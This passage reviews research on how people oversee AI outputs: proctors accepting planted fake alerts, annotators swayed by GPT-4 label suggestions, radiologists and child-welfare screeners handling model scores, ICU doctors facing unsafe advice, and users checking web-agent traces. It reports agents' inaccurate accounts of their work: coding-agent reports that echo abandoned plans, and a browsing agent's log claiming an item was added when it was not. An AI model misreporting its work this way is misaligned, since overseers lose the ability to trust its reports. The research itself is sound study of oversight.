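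Under the opposite assumption, that every genuine alert was correct, sensitivity (d′) would still have risen from about 1.3 to 1.7, so proctors had not simply become more willing to reject. To measure the downside of the change, Duolingo would need recordings of people known to have copied, such as actors.

### Differences by nationality

Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of fake alerts about Western test-takers but only 18% (about 5 of 28) of those about Chinese test-takers. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Proctors also rejected fewer alerts about Indian test-takers, but the evidence was weaker because there were only 15 people (p = 0.088).

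Under the revised guidelines, the gap between Chinese and Western test-takers shrank from 50 points to 16, while the gap between Indian and Western test-takers stayed at 28 or 29 points. The paper's abstract associates the revised guidelines with more consistent decisions across groups, but this is true only of the Chinese test-takers. Only the Chinese group's own rise was statistically reliable. The Western group's rise is also described as reliable in the paper's discussion, but its p-value in the results is 0.104, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

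These differences would harm honest candidates. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest candidates in every group, it would produce 100 false alerts for every 10,000 honest candidates of each nationality. At the rates in the first experiment, proctors would uphold 32 of those alerts for Western candidates, 60 for Indian candidates and 82 for Chinese candidates. At the rates in the second, they would uphold 13, 42 and 29 respectively. A detector with the same error rate for every group can therefore still lead to unequal treatment after human review.

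The experiments don't show why proctors treated the groups differently. Belzak and colleagues suggest a mismatch between proctors and test-takers, since 46% of proctors come from the Americas, 24% from Europe and only 13% from Asia. An earlier Duolingo study, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), supports this idea. It found that proctors were less likely to report violations by people of similar nationality to their own than by others. But the fake-alert analysis did not compare proctors of different nationalities, and the groups were so small that a few candidates who happened to look away a lot could have shifted the results.

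The earlier study also found signs that decisions based on AI alerts were less prone to this bias than decisions based on human evaluation alone. The two findings are compatible. A correct alert gives all proctors the same useful information to start from. When the alert is wrong, the outcome for an honest candidate depends entirely on how the proctor judges the recording, so any bias in that judgement has its full effect.

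### Did the alert change the search or the verdict?

A false alert can mislead a proctor in two ways. Without an alert, a proctor might not notice a candidate glancing to the left 12 minutes into the exam, or might assume the candidate was thinking. If the software flags that moment, one proctor might replay the scene, see the glance and take it as evidence that the candidate was reading from a note. Another might see nothing odd in the replay but accept the alert anyway because the software is usually right.

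In the first case, the alert changed where proctors looked and how the glance appeared to them, while in the second it replaced their own evidence. Belzak and colleagues recorded only whether proctors accepted or rejected each alert, so their data can show the effect on verdicts but not on the search. Ortmann Lee describes the result as automation bias, with proctors unthinkingly deferring to the AI, which may be true of some of them. But proctors still accepted 29% of fake alerts after Duolingo had told them to accept an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour. Some may have ignored the instruction, and others may have believed they had seen something.

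Even the size of the effect on verdicts is uncertain, because no second group of proctors reviewed the same recordings without alerts. Earlier proctors had passed all the recordings, which suggests that the alerts made a large difference. But the researchers chose only recordings that had passed, and a different proctor might have objected to a few without seeing an alert. Eye movements are one of the main signs of copy-typing, and Duolingo's figures show that proctors agree less about whether someone looked away too much than about plagiarism.

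*AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes another Duolingo tool, which guides the proctor's search more openly. It estimates where a candidate is looking. When the proctor selects a region of a gaze plot, the tool highlights every moment on the video timeline when the candidate's gaze fell there. This could save a lot of time, but it could also make innocent glances look like a pattern, because the proctor sees them one after another without the ordinary behaviour in between.

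Researchers could separate the two effects by showing several proctors the same recording, with the fake alert placed at different moments. If proctors tend to cite evidence near the alert wherever it is placed, the alert is steering their search. Duolingo may already collect some of the data needed, since its job advertisement says proctors document where possible infractions appear. A log of which parts they played or replayed would show whether they looked anywhere else.

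### Hidden planting and its limits

Unlike people in a laboratory, Duolingo's proctors had no reason to suspect they were being tested. They had their usual workload and their usual reasons to trust an alert, and they believed a real person's score depended on their verdict. The 50% figure is therefore better evidence about daily practice than a laboratory result would be.

The drawback is that fake alerts may differ from the detector's real mistakes. The detector makes a real mistake when honest typing resembles copying, but it had found almost nothing suspicious in the sessions that the researchers used. Their average score corresponds to about 0.2% if one reads the detector's output as a probability.

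A laboratory study of face recognition suggests that real mistakes could be harder to reject. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Most pairs showed strangers whom one of four commercial algorithms would wrongly match. At the loosest security setting, which lets through roughly one false match in 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, people wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest, which lets through roughly one in 100,000 to a million, they accepted 21%, and their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A stricter algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but the pairs it still wrongly matches also look alike to people.

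If proctoring works the same way, Duolingo's experiments underestimate how often proctors accept false alerts that occur in real use. The comparison is imperfect because the face reviewers judged the same thing as the algorithm, while proctors mainly judge a candidate's eyes and surroundings, which may look no more suspicious when the typing is unusual. The face reviewers also never saw the algorithm's verdict, so they made mistakes because the task was difficult, not because they deferred to a machine.

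### Fairness to test-takers and staff

The experiments didn't affect anyone's score, because Duolingo had already certified the results. But if an accepted fake alert stayed on file, it could count against an honest person who retakes the exam, because Duolingo monitors for repeated suspicious activity across tests. More seriously, if proctors accepted 82% of fake alerts about Chinese test-takers, they may also have upheld many false alerts about candidates outside the experiment under the same guidelines. An employer that discovers this has good reason to reopen those cases.

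The proctors did not know that their employer was deceiving them. They are contractors whose accuracy Duolingo scores every month, and the company has retrained proctors whose decisions differed noticeably from their colleagues'. A proctor who upheld a fake alert because of irregular typing was applying a criterion from the written guidelines, so blaming them for the mistake would be unfair. Researchers can make such a study fairer to staff by reporting only group results and telling staff about the deception afterwards. They could also announce in advance that some alerts will be fake without saying which, but this would probably make proctors more suspicious and the study less realistic. Deception is a greater concern when a company routinely plants errors to check its reviewers' work.

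### Annotators shown a model's labels

Proctors are supposed to establish whether something happened, but annotators often make judgements with no single right answer, which may make a plausible suggestion even harder to resist. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 people recruited through Prolific. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotes from New York community discussions about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" as a reason for a health decision. Five people labelled each quote.

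One group worked without help. A second saw a list of "Suggested tags" from OpenAI's GPT-4 under each quote, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the interface. The researchers then calculated the overlap, the share of GPT-4's labels that enough of the five annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
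|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Overlap at least doubled by every standard. People adopted most of the labels even when told they came from AI. They agreed unanimously most often when the labels were already highlighted. Unlike the proctor experiments, this one had a comparison group without suggestions, so it shows more clearly how much the AI changed people's verdicts.

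Researchers often treat a majority of annotators as the answer key when they evaluate a model. They commonly score the model with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the model's labels that are in the key) with recall (R, the share of the key's labels that the model found):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 quotes. Annotators working alone also apply it to 20, but only 8 of the quotes are the same, so the model's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. Other annotators see the model's choices first, accept 16 and add 4 of their own. The model's labels haven't changed, but its F1 rises to 0.8 because the answer key now contains more of them.

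This is close to what Schroeder and colleagues found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. When they repeated the test with Llama, an open model from Meta, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. Unassisted annotators found 4 quotes in which people said they had based a health decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

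The higher scores might partly reflect real improvement. With 20 labels to consider, unassisted annotators may have missed some that applied, and the suggestions could have reminded people of them. People with suggestions spent longer on each quote (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54 for those without), although they spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions. They failed basic comprehension questions about as often as the others. They also felt more confident, but that doesn't show they were right. To tell whether the suggestions corrected annotators or just swayed them, researchers would need a separate answer key from experts who had not seen the suggestions.

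Using suggestions from a different model might not solve the problem. When the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, well above its score against labels from unassisted people. The two models apparently interpret the quotes in some of the same ways, so suggestions from one could also inflate the other's score.

Proctors' verdicts can also become training labels. Ortmann Lee warns that if reviewers approve alerts without thinking and a company trains on their approvals, the next detector will be trained on the previous one's mistakes as if they were correct. Rejections can be misleading labels as well. Duolingo used to ask proctors only whether to flag the candidate after a headphone alert. If the software had spotted a hearing aid, proctors answered no to avoid punishing the candidate, and the answer counted against the detector even though it had correctly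 found something in the person's ear. Duolingo now asks separately whether the detection was correct and whether the candidate broke a rule.

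## Radiologists and child-welfare screeners using model predictions

Radiologists and child-welfare screeners often have evidence that the model lacks, whereas a proctor who doubts an alert has little besides the recording. A radiologist can pull up a patient's earlier scans, and a screener has talked to the person who reported the family. Researchers have studied both groups in their ordinary work, as Klein's team did with fire commanders. The tools were in use between 2016 and about 2021, so the results describe how people worked with the models of that time.

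### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on ten months of observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. The researchers took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning to trainees, so the researchers heard something close to a think-aloud, although doctors may be more thorough than usual in front of an audience.

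In all three departments, radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI result, which came without an explanation. The result differed from their view in most cases.

| Diagnosis | Main evidence | AI result | Usual response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | A CT scan made up of many thin slices | Circles around suspected nodules (small growths) | Examined the marked spots and often changed the diagnosis |
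| Breast cancer | Mammograms | Shapes around suspected cancers | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them |
| Bone age in children | One X-ray of a hand, compared with a textbook | An age in years and months | Looked at the same images again and kept their estimate |

When the lung tool's results differed from the radiologist's, it was usually because the tool had marked a spot that the radiologist had not. The radiologist would zoom in and scroll through the neighbouring slices. A white spot that continued from slice to slice was probably a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly could be a nodule. Radiologists also changed the contrast and checked whether the spot had grown since an earlier scan. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist checked three marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He could judge each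 spot from the scan without ever learning why the tool had marked it.

Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Over the years, the tool had marked so many harmless scars and calcium deposits that most of the radiologists no longer expected to learn anything from it. They also gave little weight to a missing mark, and would not cancel a biopsy of a worrying area just because the tool had not marked it. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. The tool may have been right, but nobody could be sure without long-term follow-up.

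The bone-age radiologists had more time to think, but little information they could use to check the tool's results. The textbook's standard images are a year apart, so a result such as "11 years 8 months" puzzled them. One doctor estimated that a boy's bone age was between eight and nine, while the tool's estimate was close to ten. She looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new, and kept her estimate. There was software that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each result, but the hospital had not installed it.

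Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how much the tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. Three departments are too few to separate these factors' effects. The lung tool may also have been more useful than the others. The study also cannot show which department made better diagnoses. A radiologist who adds two nodules after the tool flags them may have found two early cancers or sent a healthy person for needless scans.

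### A fault in the risk scores

Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. Two models estimate how likely each child is to be placed in care outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest score for any child on either model. If any child's score for placement in care is 18 or more, a flag appears, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

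For some time, a fault in the system made some of these scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Researchers could not ethically plant such errors in real cases, so the fault was a rare opportunity to study them.

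If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of reports at a given score whether that score was right or wrong. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, but about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

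The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. Screeners treated them much like correct scores except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those with a mistaken flag. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, counted only 41 mistaken flags in a slightly different selection of reports. With so few cases, the true rate behind an observed 57% could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 71%.

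This second analysis accounted for the type of allegation, the time of year and the individual screener. It covered 10,946 reports. The score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most errors were small, and the score was off by more than five points in only 10% of cases.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that the fault did not affect reports at random. Among reports that should have had the same score, screeners were more likely to investigate those scored too low than those scored correctly (the odds were about 1.7 times as high). If screeners had only been correcting for the fault, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Investigations of the underestimated families more often led to help, so those families were probably in more danger than even the correct score indicated.

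The new results for the 41 mistaken flags were the opposite of those in the first paper. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate when a flag appeared by mistake, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to help. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical reliability, but together they suggest some automation bias when rejecting a score required a supervisor's approval.

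### What the screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, visited the same hotline about five years after the tool was introduced. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked 11 of them to think aloud while being watched at work. The researchers saw 21 decisions that involved the score, of which seven were recommendations by call screeners and 14 were decisions by supervisors. They also asked questions during the work, which may have drawn out more reasons than the workers would usually have considered.

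Workers relied mainly on the details of the allegation and on who was making it. The tool's data described the allegation only by broad category, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", and recorded several of the workers' cues poorly or not at all.

| Cue | How workers interpreted it |
|---|---|
| Parents in a dispute keep reporting each other | Repeated reports push up the score without showing that the child is in danger |
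| The child's father is in jail and has no contact with the child | His record raises the score, but he poses no immediate threat |
| A parent has an old criminal record but a clean last ten years | The parent has started a new life |
| The caller comes from a different culture from the family | The caller may have misunderstood what they saw |
| A relative who may be dangerous is visiting | The child may be at risk despite a low score |

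These observations only partly support the explanation De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed, that screeners checked the score against information the tool didn't have, although Kawakami and colleagues say they support it. Most of the cues are reasons to think a high score overstates the danger, but the strongest evidence from the fault concerns scores that were too low. A screener could have corrected many of those by reading the county's records, which still contained the history the tool had lost.

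The workers knew much less about the model than about the families. Its designers had withheld the details so that nobody could manipulate the inputs to get a desired score. Workers bet on what a score would be, or ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Their guesses were often good but sometimes wrong. For example, they believed that naming more people in a report raised the score, but the model lowered the score for each additional child.

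Screeners also did not always act on their own judgement. Managers held monthly meetings about how often staff rejected flagged scores, and some workers said they had accepted high scores they disagreed with because someone was tracking rejections. Rejecting a score also required a written explanation, which many considered a waste of time. These pressures could explain the apparent automation bias around mistaken flags, since screeners may have investigated families to avoid trouble rather than because they believed the scores.

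A worker could sincerely disagree with the model without either being wrong, because the model predicted what would happen to a child over two years, while workers mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. A teenager who skips school, for example, might have a high chance of entering care eventually but be in no immediate danger.

### Did anyone detect the error?

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe screeners as able to identify cases in which the score was too low. Their description suggests that screeners looked at the score, realised it was wrong and overruled it, but a screener who never looked at the score could have produced the same figures.

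Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12. The first family's score is correct, but the second's should have been 18 because the database query missed three earlier reports. A screener reads both families' records without seeing the scores. She finds nothing alarming about the first family and sees the three earlier reports about the second, so she investigates only the second. In the data, she appears to have followed the correct score and overruled the wrong one.

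Real screeners did use the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of the reports that should have carried a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But the fault hid the flag in 69% of the cases that should have had one, and screeners investigated those cases about as often as the ones where it appeared. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the cases with a hidden flag still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history. If so, screeners were considering some of the same factors as the model but using the correct records, which again would not require them to notice an error.

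The effect on racial disparities fits this account. At the same overall rate of investigation, the tool alone would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, while screeners selected 62% and 53%. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the score differently depending on race, and concluded that the gap was narrower because screeners considered more than the score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) adds that workers reduced the disparities whether they meant to or not. One worker, for instance, considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant.

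Screeners kept many wrong scores from leading to wrong decisions, mainly by continuing to use their own evidence, but there is little to suggest that they knew the tool was malfunctioning. A screener who makes the right decision without reporting a problem gives the county no reason to look for one. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped reading the records.

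To show that workers detect wrong scores, researchers would need to record a worker doubting a particular score, for instance by remarking that it seemed too low for a family with so many earlier reports. The closest example in Kawakami's study is a supervisor who reran the tool and saw a score drop from 14 to 7, although nothing in the case had apparently changed. Experiences like this led some workers to distrust the tool in general, which would not help them identify which scores were wrong.

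### Where doctors look after bad advice

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) points out that eye tracking can show whether a reviewer goes back to the evidence, which the final decision cannot show. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the doses.

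The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves, making four safe and two dangerously high or low. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe recommendations in the paper's summary includes cases where doctors only asked for a senior opinion. Many would have asked anyway, since they did so in 40% of cases before seeing any advice.

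The rate of false alarms matters if most advice is safe. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is unsafe. At these rates, doctors who saw 1,000 recommendations would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. They would soon learn that the advice they objected to was usually harmless by the researchers' standard, and might object less often.

The eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, whose gaze settled on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the explanations on that screen, or at the patient's chart or monitor. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that doctors were trying to work out what was wrong with the advice.

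This doesn't mean the doctors ignored the evidence, since they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and could compare the advice with their own answer from memory. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough that most specialists would find them inappropriate, so the experiment is a good test of whether doctors reject advice far from their own view, but not of whether they would catch a subtler mistake. The doctors were under no time pressure, and a third of the advice was unsafe, which is probably much more than they would meet in practice.

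Other experiments with radiologists are less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

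| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. But researcher Michael Bernstein told the medical journal AJMC (2026) that in his team's work, too, AI mistakes led radiologists to misjudge cases they had judged correctly without AI.

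Having the evidence, the mammogram itself, in front of them did not protect these radiologists. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed did almost the opposite, dismissing nearly everything the tool marked. Neither habitual acceptance nor habitual dismissal helps a reviewer tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The groups probably differed partly because they had come to expect different things from the tool. Dratsch's participants had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the radiologists at the hospital had put up with useless marks for years.

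Gaze data could show whether misled radiologists skip the suspicious area or look at it and misjudge it, but such data are scarce. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a pilot study of chest X-rays, had only three readers and did not analyse how they responded to false marks.

### The value of independent evidence

A second opinion helps most when it goes wrong in different cases from the first. Let m₁ be the share of dangerous cases that the model misses, m₂ the share that the reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

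m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If the model and the reviewer each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their misses are unrelated (r = 0), only 4% of those cases get past both. That rises to 12% if r is 0.5, and to 20% if they always miss the same cases, because the reviewer then catches nothing the model missed. Using both can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, their errors are unrelated, and the county investigates whenever either flags a case, it would investigate 19% of harmless cases.

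A reviewer's errors can be related to the model's because both use the same data, or because the reviewer is swayed by the model's answer. Allegheny's screeners were fairly well protected against both. They talked to callers, which the model could not do, and they usually researched the family before running the tool. The bone-age radiologists also formed their view first, but they had only the same X-ray to consult when they disagreed with the model.

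A tool may also prompt people to look for their own evidence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the score mechanically, and notes of their discussions suggest that they shifted their attention to information that complemented it. The trial is stronger evidence than the Allegheny fault that workers and a model can do well together, although it did not test how workers would respond to a miscalculated score.

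Future screeners may be less able to judge a case without the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that many of the screeners in their data had learned the job before the tool existed, so they had practice interpreting the raw records. They wondered whether newcomers would do as well. When Kawakami and colleagues later visited, four of the nine call screeners they met had never done the job without the tool.

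## Users checking what a web-browsing agent did

Allegheny's screeners could overrule a wrong score because they had read the family's records themselves. Someone who sends an AI agent to compare prices or fill a shopping cart usually has no answer of their own to check the agent's against, since getting one would mean doing the task. They have the trace, which is the record an agent shows of its plan, actions and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to find mistakes.

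Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. In the first study, the researchers watched people work with it. In the second, they compared three ways of summarising a trace, and in the third they tested a new display against the existing one. For the last two studies, they chose tasks with known answers and used real runs, some of which the agent had got wrong, rather than planting errors.

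### What the trace contains

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user types a task and the agent proposes a plan of a few steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan before accepting it. As the agent works, a column of text lists each action. When the agent finishes a step, the actions collapse under a short summary, and the user can expand them again. A second panel shows the browser live and keeps screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The user can pause the agent or take over the browser at any time. At the end, the agent gives a final answer with a summary of how it got there.

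A language model writes the text, including the summaries, and can be wrong about what happened. A screenshot shows what was on the page, but the user has to find the right one and know what to look for.

### Three tasks at once

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people often want to do something else while an agent works. The researchers encouraged them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues appear to report the same sessions. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

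| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 | An item was missing from the cart |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent guessed the youth price |

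The failed pizza order shows how a trace can mislead. The user had asked for pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the user believed it, but only two were in the cart. Checking the cart in the browser would have revealed the mistake.

These figures count failures by the user and the agent together, so they are not miss rates. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Both asked for the resident price, but the agent failed to find it.

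Some participants checked much more than others. One went through the code and all the screenshots, while another glanced at the results as they appeared. Several checked the trace only if the final answer looked wrong. This is faster but does little to catch a guessed price, because the saving calculated from it looks normal. One participant noticed that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust the answer anyway.

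### Changing ideas of a correct result

Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added items to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for the results in a different format. When the restaurant's website had problems, one participant switched to comparing several vendors. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was probably good enough. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

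The researchers adjusted their standard of correctness to each user's changes. They also accepted the agent's default choices unless the user had asked for something else, so they counted failures leniently. An agent could meet every written requirement and still return a result the user doesn't want, because people form some preferences only after they see the options. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar constructed preferences among chatbot raters.

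Catch rates are also harder to define when users accept incomplete results. Someone who accepts five recipes out of six may not have missed anything if five were always enough. But they may have lowered their standard because correcting the result would take effort. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking people, before the agent starts, whether they would accept an incomplete list.

### Flowchart, citation and specification

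Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive, and some struggled to regain context when they returned to a task. For the second study, the researchers therefore made three kinds of summary by hand. This study had 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first. They imagined returning to a finished task and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the information they had. They thought aloud as they worked and could consult the full trace at any time.

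The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, as linked boxes. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick next to each one the agent had met. It then listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. In all three displays, clicking an item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted.

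| Display | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The difference between 39% and 65% comes from about 23 judgements for each display, or 9 right verdicts compared with 15. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 54 percentage points. More importantly, each display had its own set of tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the specification may have had easier tasks.

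The scoring also differed between displays, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. People spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification. They consulted the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. The specification may have helped partly because it left people unsure enough to look further.

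Participants didn't enjoy reading the full trace and, on average, ranked it last when asked which display they preferred. But the eight who were also asked which display would best help them check an answer valued its detail and ranked it first.

### When a reasonable process passes for a right answer

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. Half of them said something like this at least once. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others pointed to the evidence shown, although several people hadn't opened all the screenshots.

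Users can catch some mistakes by judging whether the agent's process was reasonable. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that people with children had recommended. A participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, so the answer couldn't be relied on. An overview makes a missing step like this easy to see.

A flowchart of an agent's steps is much less useful when the agent takes the right step but does it badly. To compare aquarium passes with daily tickets, for example, an agent should look up the prices, multiply the ticket price by the number of visits, and subtract. The flowchart looks the same whether the agent got the youth price from the aquarium or guessed it. As agents get better at planning, more of their remaining mistakes will probably be of this kind, and a reasonable plan will become weaker evidence of a right answer.

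The cue also fits Klein's model of expert decisions. Some participants trusted the agent because it had done what they would have done, and questioned it when it hadn't.

The evidence that a reasonable process misled people comes mainly from the reasons they gave, and the stocking shoppers showed how unreliable such reasons can be. The flowchart's low score is consistent with the explanation but can't confirm it, because the tasks were different. A better test would show people the same wrong answer with either a sensible-looking or an odd sequence of steps, and compare how many accepted it in each case.

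A written report can also make a process look more orderly than it was. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plans, logs and final reports from thousands of sessions with coding agents. On average, the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, though much of this omission is unavoidable because a typical session had 59 actions. But the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done. If the same is true of web agents, a reviewer who relies on the report will see a reasonable process even where the agent did not follow it.

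### Testing a new display

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. The old display had the same trace without these additions.

The 12 participants had not taken part in the earlier studies. Each judged four results with each display, two correct and two wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They had about five minutes per task and could use a browser to check whatever they wanted. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks between the displays, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the second study.

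They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare effects on seconds, percentages and rating scales. For two separate groups,

g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation (a measure of how much individual values vary within the groups), and J is a correction for small samples, equal to about 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9). Without the correction, small samples tend to exaggerate an effect. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

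For example, when people correctly identified a wrong result, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the pooled standard deviation of 61.7 gives −0.67. There were 13 such judgements with each display, so J is 0.97 and g is −0.65. The negative sign means people were faster with the new display.

| | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
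|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to identify a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from sound results, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The published figures imply that they caught the same number of wrong results with each display, 13 of 24 (54%).

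People's confidence also became a worse guide to whether the results they accepted were sound. With the old display, their average confidence was 5.05 when they accepted a sound result and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. People using the old display could have caught some of their mistakes by rechecking the results they felt unsure about, but this would have helped much less with the new display.

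The ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace that it was met, even if the claim was false. A user who saw the tick as confirmation was counting the agent's claim twice, much as Duolingo's proctors did when they confirmed a typing alert by looking at the typing. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem completely confident.

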